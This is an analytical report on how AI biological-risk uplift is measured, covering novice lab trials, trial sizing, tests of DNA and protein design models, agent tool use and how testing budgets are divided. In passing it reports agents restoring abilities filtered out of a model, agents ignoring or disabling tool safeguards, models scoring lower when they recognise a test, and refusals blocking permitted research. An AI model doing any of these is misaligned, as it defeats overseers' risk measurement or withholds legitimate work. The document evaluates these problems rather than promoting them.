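The researchers also split the work into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In a model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

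Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour. At an assumed $20 an hour, wages would come to about $450,000, not counting staff, materials and rent. The Los Alamos team says a study of this kind can take weeks to months and that running one for every new model isn't viable. It suggests that several organisations share the cost of a large trial, find out where AI helps, and build quick tests around those points.

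A trial in which many novices succeeded with AI and few succeeded without it would provide the best evidence of uplift that testers can ethically get. It still wouldn't show that the same people could carry out an attack. Hong's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything and worked on the tasks separately. Making a trial more realistic soon becomes illegal as well as dangerous. According to Hindustan Times, making parts of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

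### How many people does a trial need?

Researchers can estimate this before they start. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, and the researchers want to know if AI doubles that to 10%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. This chance is the trial's *power*. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

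*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. Their sum, squared, is 7.84. The term in square brackets is the variation due to chance in the two groups' results, which here is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing that by the square of the difference (0.05² = 0.0025) gives 55, and multiplying 55 by 7.84 gives about 430.

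Two groups of 430 make 860 people, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If they attended as long as Hong's participants did, they would work about 127,000 hours, which would cost $2.5 million in wages at $20 an hour.

The number depends heavily on what the researchers expect to find, as these examples show.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
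|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 1% | 11% | 85 |
| 55% | 69% | 200 |

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. A group of forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. But the tasks were much harder than pilot tests had suggested, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The fourth row shows Righetti's laboratory threshold. His 100 participants would give each group 50 people, well short of the 85 needed. The last row shows Hong's cell culture result, which would have needed more than twice as many people to confirm.

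Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because there is no room to see an improvement if most people succeed anyway. That is good advice if researchers expect AI to make a dramatic difference. If AI only doubles the success rate, a very hard task is a bad choice, because detecting a doubling from 5% takes more than five times as many people as detecting a doubling from 20% (see table).

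They also doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much, and that a detailed record of how participants use AI and where they go wrong is more valuable. That approach makes sense for finding out *how* AI helps, but it is less helpful to a government that must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, since that depends on how large the effect is.

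Their rule of thumb for the size of the AI group is too low for rare successes. For an attacker with only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest about 100 people, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But if each person has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 will have no successes 37% of the time. It takes about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

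Researchers can learn more from a smaller trial by recording how far each person gets, as Hong's team did, because a pass-or-fail result discards most of that information. They could also let everyone attempt every stage, even after failing the previous one, as the Los Alamos team recommends. This would show which stage stops people.

### Why don't good answers lead to good laboratory work?

Language models outscore experts on written virology problems, yet they made little measurable difference to novices' performance in a laboratory. One explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to tell at a glance whether cells are healthy. If lack of this knowledge is the main obstacle, models could keep improving on written tests without making beginners much more dangerous.

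Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people who worked in cold war weapons programmes, says that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They think models can explain the important parts of such work well enough for a motivated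 person to follow.

Their conversations show what a model can explain, but not that a beginner could do it. The bomb-maker is also a single case, and people know about him because he succeeded. Chemicals, unlike pathogens, also don't have to be kept alive. Still, the example is a fair reply to the claim that technical work is impossible without a teacher.

Hong's trial doesn't fully support either side. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on careful handling and a trained eye, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Many more failed at joining pieces of DNA, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right materials. Language models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. These are errors in ordinary written knowledge, which better models could correct. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says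 that newer models seem less likely to make such mistakes.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This supports the idea that beginners need to see some techniques performed, but it also means that some of this supposedly tacit knowledge is already free online.

Participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture. But participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much. Hong and colleagues think that written tests may overstate how useful models are to untrained novices, while their trial may understate what more skilled users could do.

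The dispute affects which tests a shared suite needs. If wrong answers are the main obstacle, cheap written tests should give useful warning, because scores will rise as the mistakes disappear. If the main obstacle is hands-on skill, written scores will keep rising while the danger changes little, and only laboratory trials will reveal when it does change.

A trial could help settle this by adding a third group that receives correct written instructions for the same harmless tasks. If that group did much better than the group with AI, the models' mistakes would be the likely obstacle. If it failed just as often, the problem would be carrying out the instructions. Adding the group would make the trial 50% larger.

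## How should models trained on biological data, and agents that use them, be tested?

Evo 2 is a biological AI model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It takes DNA as input and returns more DNA or an estimate of how plausible a sequence is. It can't take the Virology Capabilities Test because it can't read a question about a failed experiment or pick out the true statements from a list.

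Testers can still give such a model exercises. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave earlier versions of Evo part of a well-known microbial gene and had them fill in the rest. Even this simple task is hard to score, because a model may reproduce the natural gene from memory, which shows little skill at design, and a completion that looks quite different from the natural gene might still work well in a cell.

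AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, and other biological AI models propose a sequence that would fold into a given shape. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, expects this variety to make general test sets hard to develop. A shared suite would probably need a separate group of tests for each kind of output, and scores from different groups would not be directly comparable.

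### Ranking mutations

Testers usually replace question sets with prediction benchmarks, which compare a model's predictions with existing experimental results. ProteinGym is a public collection of such benchmarks. In many of them, the model ranks a large number of slightly altered versions of a protein by how well they work, and testers compare its ranking with laboratory measurements.

The standard score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. If *d* is the gap between a version's rank in the laboratory and its rank in the model's list, and *n* is the number of versions, the score is:

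*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The table shows an invented protein with five versions, ranked by two invented models.

| Version | Rank in the laboratory | Rank from model P | Rank from model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For both models, the squared gaps add up to 12, so both score 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. This score is realistic, since several established models score between 0.37 and 0.43 in a table of ProteinGym results in *Evolutionary profiles for protein fitness prediction*. Despite the equal scores, someone who could make only each model's top three versions would get the best one with model Q and miss it with model P.

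A suite should therefore also report recall, the share of the best versions that a model finds. The two measures can rank real models differently, too. In the same table, the model ProGen2 XL has a higher rank correlation than the model CARP (0.391 versus 0.368) but slightly lower recall (0.199 versus 0.208).

ProteinGym also shows that testers can't use size to choose which models to test. Rivera notes that a small model, with only a handful of easily understood parameters, ranked tenth of 72 on one set of ProteinGym's benchmarks. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. AlphaFold 3 was above that threshold, but RFdiffusion, which can design entirely new proteins, used about 650 times less computing and fell far below it.

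### What did leaving out viruses do to Evo 2?

As a safety measure, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) from its training data. They then reused ProteinGym to check the effect. The model's estimates showed essentially no correlation with the laboratory results for proteins from viruses that infect people, though they were useful for ranking altered versions of many other proteins.

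Other evidence supports this. When users prompted Evo 2 for the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black measured a median *perplexity* of 3.6 for Evo 2 on viruses that infect people. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely letters a model is choosing between at each position, so blind guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4.

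The ProteinGym check is quick, cheap and safe, because it uses published experiments and produces no new designs. It is good evidence that Evo 2, as released, can't predict which changes a human virus would tolerate, but weaker evidence about why. *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses* compared eight models on 47 sets of viral experiments and found that they performed markedly differently on viral and non-viral proteins. A model can therefore do badly on viruses even if none were excluded from its training data.

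A better check compares two versions of a model that differ only in their training data. A similar comparison exists for ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Rivera reports that the open version, whose developers had removed viral and other worrying data, was much worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations than a version trained without that filter. Filtering barely reduced the open version's general performance. Developers who filter their data could be asked to train a small unfiltered version for comparison, although that version would need careful protection.

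A high viral score would also be hard to interpret, because the experiments measure properties such as how well a protein binds to a cell, and a virus needs many properties at once to spread between people. Rivera says such scores are difficult to map onto risk, and recommends developing tests closer to uplift trials, which would measure how much a model helps a non-expert design a hazardous molecule or a safe substitute for one.

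The result also applies only to the model as released. Evo 2 is fully open, so anyone can download it and train it further. Two research groups had already shown that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Righetti and colleagues found that a coding agent helped an experienced AI engineer with no background in biology do the same, though the improvement on viruses held back for testing was not statistically significant. They think the resulting model poses little risk because better ones are already public. Still, their result is a good reason to test open models twice, once as released and once after specialists have privately tried to recover what the developers removed.

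### Harmless substitutes

Testers can check a model's predictions against the results of past experiments, but a new design has no past results to check against. They can use other programs to predict whether the design will fold or function, but those programs also make mistakes. Confirming that a design works requires a laboratory experiment, and if the design is dangerous, a successful experiment would create the hazard the testers were worried about.

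Rivera reports that at a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design isn't a hazard until someone makes it, and that finding a good one takes extensive laboratory screening. Rivera accepts this for now but expects designs to need less screening as models improve. If that happens, a suite that required laboratory proof would provide warnings very late.

Proxy tasks are the main way around the problem. An earlier study used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern so that they might evade the software that DNA sellers use to screen orders. Its findings led to fixes, but the work was done entirely on computers, so nobody knew whether the redesigned proteins would function. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues investigated this in the laboratory, using safe proteins as stand-ins.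 A later RAND report cites their work as a sign that current tools still have limited ability to produce proteins that both evade screening and function.

A valid proxy must require the same skills as the dangerous task and be about as difficult. The model should also have had similar amounts of relevant training data for both. With Evo 2, this last condition is badly violated if a tester uses a harmless bacterial protein as a stand-in for a viral one. The tester would find a capable model and miss the effect of leaving viruses out of its training data. Proxies from outside the removed data will generally make filtered models look more dangerous than they are.

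RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) shows other ways a proxy can mislead. Agents used ESM3 to redesign two proteins, a harmless one that glows green and one from the surface of an influenza virus. The instructions for ESM3 included a tutorial on the green protein, and all the data for it were in one place. For the influenza protein, agents had to combine data from two databases, and many failed to. More detailed prompts helped with the green protein but seemed to make results worse with the influenza protein. Two of the most capable models also refused the influenza task or ran into filters. Testing only the green protein would therefore have missed differences between the tasks in both difficulty and safeguards.

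Testers can check a proxy by running several models on both the proxy and the sensitive task, wherever the sensitive task is safe to do on a computer. If the models rank in roughly the same order on both, the proxy is probably useful for comparing them. It may still be useless for setting a threshold, because 90% on an easy proxy could correspond to 20% on the real task. Lee and colleagues didn't make any of the proteins, so even the influenza version tested only whether agents could operate the tool.

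### What can these models design?

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examined whether AI could help design biological threats at three levels of difficulty. It found that existing tools could design simple molecules, including toxins, but were of limited use for making an existing pathogen more harmful and couldn't design a new virus.

The committee thought the main obstacle was a lack of data. AlphaFold learned from several hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had collected over decades. Scientists have shared more than 15 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, but have measured properties such as antibody evasion for only a small fraction of them. A model can't easily learn to connect a sequence with a property that nobody has recorded. Data are unusually good for the harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy,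 but researchers still needed repeated rounds of design and testing to change which cells those viruses enter.

Later that year, researchers trained versions of Evo further and used them to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked in the laboratory. The genome had only 11 genes, and *Evo 2*, an Arc Institute post on the model's first year, describes the work as a proof of concept for larger designs.

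Within months, this made part of the committee's assessment out of date. The committee had written that AI tools couldn't design a self-replicating organism "such as a virus", and a bacteriophage is a virus. The bacteriophages don't contradict the committee's formal conclusion, which covered only agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. Bacteriophages can't infect people, and designing one doesn't require a model to predict how a disease will spread through a population. The researchers also had to test their designs to find out which ones worked.

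The committee had listed four developments to watch for: "AI-enabled design of fully replicating infectious agents", accurate prediction of how a pathogen spreads and causes disease, designs that need hardly any laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories. A shared suite could regularly check for each. For designs that need less testing, it could measure how many harmless designs a laboratory has to make before one works, and how quickly that number falls from one model to the next. Bacteriophages are a reasonable proxy for the general skill of writing a short, working genome, but a poor one for designing anything that infects people, especially with models like Evo 2 that were trained on bacteriophages but not on viruses that infect people.

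### Can agents choose and run these tools?

Most biological AI models are hard to use because they often come as code with little guidance, and a mistake in preparing the data can spoil the result. Lee and colleagues tested whether agents could overcome these difficulties for someone with a life sciences background but no experience with the tools. They used seven language models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

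The first part tested whether agents could choose the right tool. Thirty-two questions asked for a tool with a particular function, such as designing proteins. Another 29 described a project that carried some risk. Agents could search the web, and answered each question both with and without a list of 53 tools. Many models scored around 80% on the questions about function, but most scores on the project questions fell between about 30% and 70%.

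Refusals explain some of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The projects may have been harder, since the researchers wrote the two sets separately instead of adding a scenario to the same questions. The sets are also small, so a score of 80% on 32 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The test can show that agents are generally good at this, but it can't rank models with similar scores.

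In the second part, agents had to run ESM3 and a tool that predicts which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies. For the second tool, they had to reproduce calculations from a published paper. Most of the models that agreed to try could do this, but few succeeded every time. Many failures came from a single slip in handling data. Grok 4.3 often gave up on ESM3 when it found that the computer had no graphics chip, although the instructions said it didn't need one.

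Lee and colleagues think a person watching the agent could have corrected many of these mistakes, in which case their results would understate what a person and an agent could do together. They didn't test this, and they had no comparison group of people working without AI, so the study doesn't measure uplift. The agents also started with the tools already installed, which removed a common source of trouble. Each agent had ten attempts per task and prompt, so if one succeeded eight times, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

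Refusals caused the largest gap in the results. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which Lee and colleagues expected to be among the most capable models, declined most of the work involving viruses, so outsiders learned least about the most important models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well as the others on the green protein task, but it was too easy to show differences among the best models. A shared suite would need harder tasks and versions of the models without safeguards.

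### Using, changing and building tools

Righetti and colleagues argue that, besides running existing tools, agents could help people change a biological AI model, for example by undoing its safeguards, or build a new one. They say that most leading developers test whether their language models give out dangerous information or help people operate biological tools. Developers don't appear to test systematically for help with changing or building biological models.

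Getting good data may be a bigger obstacle to making a dangerous biological model than building the model itself. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 today. The protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion to produce. If data are the main obstacle, an agent that writes excellent code will still have nothing to train a dangerous model on. Righetti and colleagues are unsure how far this holds, because some harmful abilities might need only a little data, and agents could gather scattered public data into a usable set.

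The Frontier Model Forum raises similar concerns in its July 2026 brief and recommends testing whether agents can re-create restricted tools from published papers or restore abilities that developers had filtered out. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. The brief's support for more tests is noteworthy because it draws on experts from the companies that would have to do the testing. However, it gives no test designs, thresholds or deadlines.

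Both abilities could be tested harmlessly. Testers could have an agent build a small model that predicts a harmless property of a protein, then score that model on held-back experiments, much as ProteinGym does. To test whether agents can undo filtering, testers could train a small model without data on a harmless group of bacteria, then measure how much of the missing ability an agent restores. These tests would be imperfect proxies, but testers could repeat them with every new language model without handling anything dangerous.

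### The model, the tool or the combination?

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to test agents and biological tools together, but a suite can't test every combination. The work behind the Global Risk Index found more than 1,100 biological tools and rated 13 of them high concern. The table shows how many tests the seven language models in Lee's study would need if each combination counted as one test.

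| What testers cover | Tests |
|---|---|
| 7 language models and 13 high-concern tools, each alone | 20 |
| Each language model with each high-concern tool | 91 |
| Each language model with each pair of high-concern tools | 546 |
| Each language model with each of 1,100 tools | 7,700 |
| Each language model with each pair of 1,100 tools | about 4.2 million |

Real projects often use several tools in sequence, so even pairs are a simplification. The software that turns a language model into an agent also affects results, and testing two versions of it would double the figure in every row except the first.

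Testing a system's parts separately is far cheaper than testing them together, and it sometimes gives a fair estimate of how the whole system performs. For example, if an agent runs a tool correctly 80% of the time, and 5% of the tool's designs work when it is run correctly, about 4% of the agent's designs should work. A laboratory would then have to make 25 designs, on average, to get one that works. But if the agent also learned to use a second program to discard bad designs, and that raised the share of working designs to 20%, the laboratory would need to make only five. Testing the agent with only one tool, or testing either tool alone, would not reveal this improvement.

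A suite could begin by having experts run each high-concern tool on its own, to find out the best it can do. It could test each new language model with a small, fixed panel of tools, perhaps one for each of the eight categories that Lee and colleagues used. It would reserve full combinations, with several tools and a harmless design made in a laboratory, for the strongest agents and the most worrying tools. Testers should also try a few of the remaining combinations at random. If one did much better than expected from the results for its parts, the cheaper tests would be missing something.

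With this arrangement, a new language model would need about eight tests, and a new high-concern tool would need two: one on its own and one with the strongest agent available. It may be harder to get anyone to test the tools at all. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to run safety tests before releasing biological AI models, but Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that developers did so for fewer than 2.5% of releases. Many of these developers are academics who, as Rivera points out, have no money even to run their models behind a controlled service. If a shared suite left this testing to them, it would produce plenty of information about the agents but very little about the tools they use.

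## With a fixed budget, how should testing be divided between breadth and depth?

A suite's breadth is the number of capabilities it covers. Depth has two parts: how closely a test resembles the real task, and how certain its result is. A test can have one without the other. WMDP-Bio, a public quiz on hazardous biology, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, so the scores in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* are accurate to within about two percentage points. But answering multiple-choice questions is very different from working in a laboratory. The Los Alamos pilot was much closer to real work, but its ten participants were too few to show whether the model had helped.

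Deep tests cost much more than shallow ones, so adding depth on a fixed budget means testing fewer capabilities. A shared suite will therefore have many cheap tests and very few deep ones, and its designers need to decide which capabilities to test in depth.

### Which stages most need a deep test?

One obvious place is the bottleneck, the stage of a threat pathway at which most attempts would fail without help. Consider an invented attack with five unnamed stages, at which an attacker's chances of success are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is:

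0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.032

The table shows how much an AI system could raise this figure by helping with a single stage.

| Stage | Chance of success | Rise in the total if AI adds 0.1 | Rise in the total if AI makes success certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100% | 900% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 11% | 11% |

A system that raised the chance at stage 3 from 0.1 to 0.3 would triple the total. A system that made the other four stages certain but didn't help with stage 3 would have almost the same effect, raising the total to 0.1. A model could therefore get perfect scores on tests of the other four stages and be no more dangerous than one that gives modest help with stage 3 alone.

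Testing errors follow the same pattern. If testers misjudge the chance of success at stage 1 by 0.1, their estimate of the overall chance will be off by about a tenth. The same error at stage 3 could double the estimate or reduce it to zero. The bottleneck therefore needs a precise test as well as a realistic one. The formula that gave 430 people per group for telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one gives about 60 for telling 10% from 30%.

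This reasoning fails if attackers have another way around stage 3. Suppose a second route has a 0.4 chance of success. An attacker who tries both routes then has a 0.46 chance of getting through (1 − 0.9 × 0.6). Raising the first route's chance from 0.1 to 0.3 would lift that to 0.58, so the total would rise by about a quarter instead of tripling. The reasoning can also fail if attackers can retry. Someone who makes ten independent attempts at a stage with a 0.1 chance has a 0.65 chance of succeeding at least once, so that stage may not be the bottleneck.

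Stages can also depend on one another. As Righetti noted of laboratory work, people who succeed only with AI are probably less able than those who succeed today. If these newcomers had a 0.2 chance at stage 4 instead of 0.5, tripling the success rate at stage 3 would multiply the total by only 1.8.

Attackers differ in what limits them. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, but still lack expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and insiders can get past checks that would stop an outsider. The review recommends separately measuring how AI affects finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure, and reporting results separately for users with different levels of expertise.

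So far, testers know most about the stages that are easiest to test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that models already give a lot of help with information, and tests of this are saturated. Help with design is substantial, but measured help with an attack from beginning to end remains low and uncertain. If physical work is the bottleneck, more written tests would improve the measurement of stages that matter less.

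### How much does another cheap test add?

Adding a cheap test increases breadth only if it measures something new. Benchmarks are redundant when a model's score on one can be used to predict its score on another. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) points out that averaging redundant scores also counts the same ability several times.

Correlation gives a rough measure of redundancy. If two tests have a correlation of *r*, each accounts for about *r*² of the variation in the other. Among the six general benchmarks and 4,576 models in *BenchScope* (2026), BBH and MMLU-Pro have a rank correlation of 0.96, so each accounts for about 92% of the variation in models' ranks on the other. By BenchScope's measure, the six together provide only about 1.7 independent signals, and removing MMLU-Pro makes almost no difference. Redundancy may be even greater in cybersecurity.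 In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a single factor explains 95% of the variation in scores on 23 tasks, though for only ten models.

These figures probably overstate how redundant the tests are for leading models. When a sample includes both very weak and very strong models, almost any two tests will rank them similarly. Among the larger models in *BenchScope*, the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro falls to 0.88, so each test leaves about 22% of the variation in the other's scores unexplained, instead of 8%. Testers of dangerous capabilities mostly care about leading models, so they need correlations measured on those models.

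A high correlation can also hide differences that matter for safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 192 language models more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks, mostly on refusals and truthfulness. They used a method from educational testing, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones, to choose 75 questions that closely reproduced the broad results of the full set. But they found 41 pairs of models that got the same score on a 40-question test, although the typical pair differed on about 1,050 of the full set's questions. If some of those questions concerned a bottleneck, two models with the same score could pose very different dangers.

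Meta's tests of Code World Model, a fairly small programming model that anyone can download, suggest that biology tests overlap too. Meta published its grid of tests in May 2026.

| | Public tests | Private tests of dual-use capabilities | Private tests of high-risk capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | LitQA, WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, Human Pathogen Capability Test |
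| Experimental design | BioLP-Bench, ProtocolQA, SeqQA | None | Meta BioProtocol Proxy |

Filling the empty cell with another quiz might add little, because the existing tests seem to measure much the same thing. Meta's tables give scores for eight biology tests, counting two versions of the BioKnowledge Proxy separately. Code World Model came last of four models on seven of them. If the tests were unrelated, we would expect it to come last on about two. However, many of the differences between scores are within the margin of error, and four models are too few to measure a correlation properly.

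All ten tests in the grid are written or automated, so Meta covered a range of subjects at a single, fairly shallow level. That was reasonable for its decision, which depended on whether the model was more capable than other open models. Redundant tests can be enough for that comparison because only the ranking matters. The tests couldn't show whether those other models were already dangerous. Meta also didn't test whether retraining the model would bring out harmful abilities, even though anyone who downloads the model could attempt this.

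Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published two months later, allows a more useful comparison. It includes BioDesign Tools, a set of five demanding tasks that agents carry out with specialised biological software. The table shows scores out of 100.

| System | WMDP-Bio | Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Virology Capabilities Test | BioDesign Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4 | 67.7 | 52.1 | 67.4 |
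| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5 | 62.9 | 44.6 | 62.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 89.0 | 61.9 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 88.4 | 55.7 | 49.7 | 39.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8 | 53.8 | 41.6 | 36.0 |

The five systems rank in the same order on WMDP-Bio, the human pathogens test and BioDesign Tools. The virology test has a rank correlation of 0.7 with BioDesign Tools. Some of this agreement may be luck, since systems next to each other in the ranking are less than two points apart on WMDP-Bio, and that test's margin of error is about two points.

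Even if the quiz, WMDP-Bio, ranks the systems correctly, it can't replace the harder test, BioDesign. Between Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1, the WMDP-Bio score rose by 0.6 points and the BioDesign score by 16. A tester with only the quiz would know which model was better but not by how much, and a threshold depends on the level a model has reached. A suite could reasonably keep one inexpensive test from each redundant group, along with any test whose results the others can't predict.

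### Spending 120 units

An invented example shows how the order of testing affects what testers find. A tester has a budget of 120 units and six capabilities to consider, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous in a new model. Screening a capability uses 5 units. The screen is 90% *sensitive*, meaning it flags 90% of dangerous capabilities, and 60% *specific*, meaning it clears 60% of harmless ones. A deep test uses 90 units, catches 95% of dangerous capabilities and never raises a false alarm. The budget covers only one deep test.

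If the tester picks one capability and deep-tests it at once, the expected number of dangerous capabilities found is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

Alternatively, the tester can screen all six for 30 units and then deep-test one that the screen flags. Each capability has a 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45 chance of being flagged. A flagged capability has a 20% chance of being dangerous (0.09 ÷ 0.45), twice as high as before the screen. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.55⁶ = 0.97. On average, this approach finds 0.97 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.185 dangerous capabilities.

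A tester who starts with the deep test has 30 units left and could spend 25 of them on screening the other five capabilities, but the remaining 5 would not be enough to follow up any flags. The table compares the two orders over 1,000 rounds of testing, with about 600 dangerous capabilities to find.

| What happens to the dangerous capabilities | Deep test first | Screens first |
|---|---|---|
| The deep test finds them | 95 | 185 |
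| The deep test misses them | 5 | 10 |
| A screen flags them, but nobody follows up | 450 | 346 |
| A screen misses them | 50 | 60 |

Starting with a screen finds almost twice as many dangerous capabilities for nearly the same money, but it still leaves most dangerous capabilities unconfirmed. Each round produces 2.7 flags on average and resolves about one, leaving about 1.7 unresolved, of which only one in five is real.

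The calculation changes if one capability would do *w* times as much harm as each of the others. A harm model like Righetti's could provide an estimate of *w*. Deep-testing that capability at once is worth 0.095*w*. Screening first is worth 0.0855*w* + 0.099, because the tester follows up the important capability if the screen flags it, and otherwise deep-tests one of the others. Screening first is better when *w* is below about 10, because the screen rarely misses the important capability and often lets the tester use the deep test on another one.

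A capability that could lead to a pandemic might well be more than ten times as harmful as one involving an agent that doesn't spread. That difference would justify testing it directly if it were the only one of its kind. If a suite covers several such capabilities, its designers would still have to choose which to test directly, and screens would help them choose.

The advantage of screening also depends on how often the screen misses dangerous capabilities. If its sensitivity were 70% instead of 90%, screening first would find 0.149 dangerous capabilities, and direct testing would become better once *w* passed about 3. Poor elicitation could cause that many misses, as could a model that does worse when it recognises a test. Brent and McKelvey warn that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security, which in this example would come from dangerous capabilities that the screen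 wrongly cleared.

The six capabilities in the example are unrelated. If they always became dangerous together, one deep test of any of them would show whether all six were dangerous, and testing the other five would add nothing. Real capabilities are probably partly related, so data on which ones improve together would also help designers divide the budget.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out a similar order of testing. New models that might reach a threshold first go through automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. An internal safety group reviews the results and can then either make a decision or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

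### Acting on unresolved flags

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people who have basic technical training make biological weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but it added stricter protections as a precaution.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the quality of the tests behind such decisions. It covered eight developers, four of which had released no information about biological testing. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch, too, thought these question sets were better at ruling out danger than at confirming it.

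Other tests were often too poorly described to interpret. For its trial of planning and acquisition, Anthropic gave a baseline of 25% for people with only the internet, and treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. Epoch pointed out that this would seem to require a score of 125%, and Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%. A deep test is expensive, and outsiders learn little from it if they can't interpret the result.

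Epoch also found that the tests barely addressed two of the sceptics' main objections: that an attacker needs hands-on skill, and that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Either skill or laboratory access could be the bottleneck. Developers had therefore tested several stages of the pathway repeatedly without establishing whether an attacker could complete the hardest ones.

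Epoch concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. These conclusions are compatible. In the invented example, a flagged capability has only a 20% chance of being dangerous, but that is far too high to ignore. Safeguards that work are worth adding whenever the harm they would prevent is more than five times their cost.

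Precaution works less well when developers rely on it for model after model. Meta wrote in July 2026 that it couldn't rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, without safeguards, had reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A government that hears the same thing about every leading model can't tell which one needs the strongest protection. False alarms affect users too, because safeguards can block legitimate research.

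A deep test can confirm or dismiss a flag. In the example, a clean result would reduce the chance that a flagged capability is dangerous from 20% to about 1%. Real trials, such as Hong's, are rarely that decisive.

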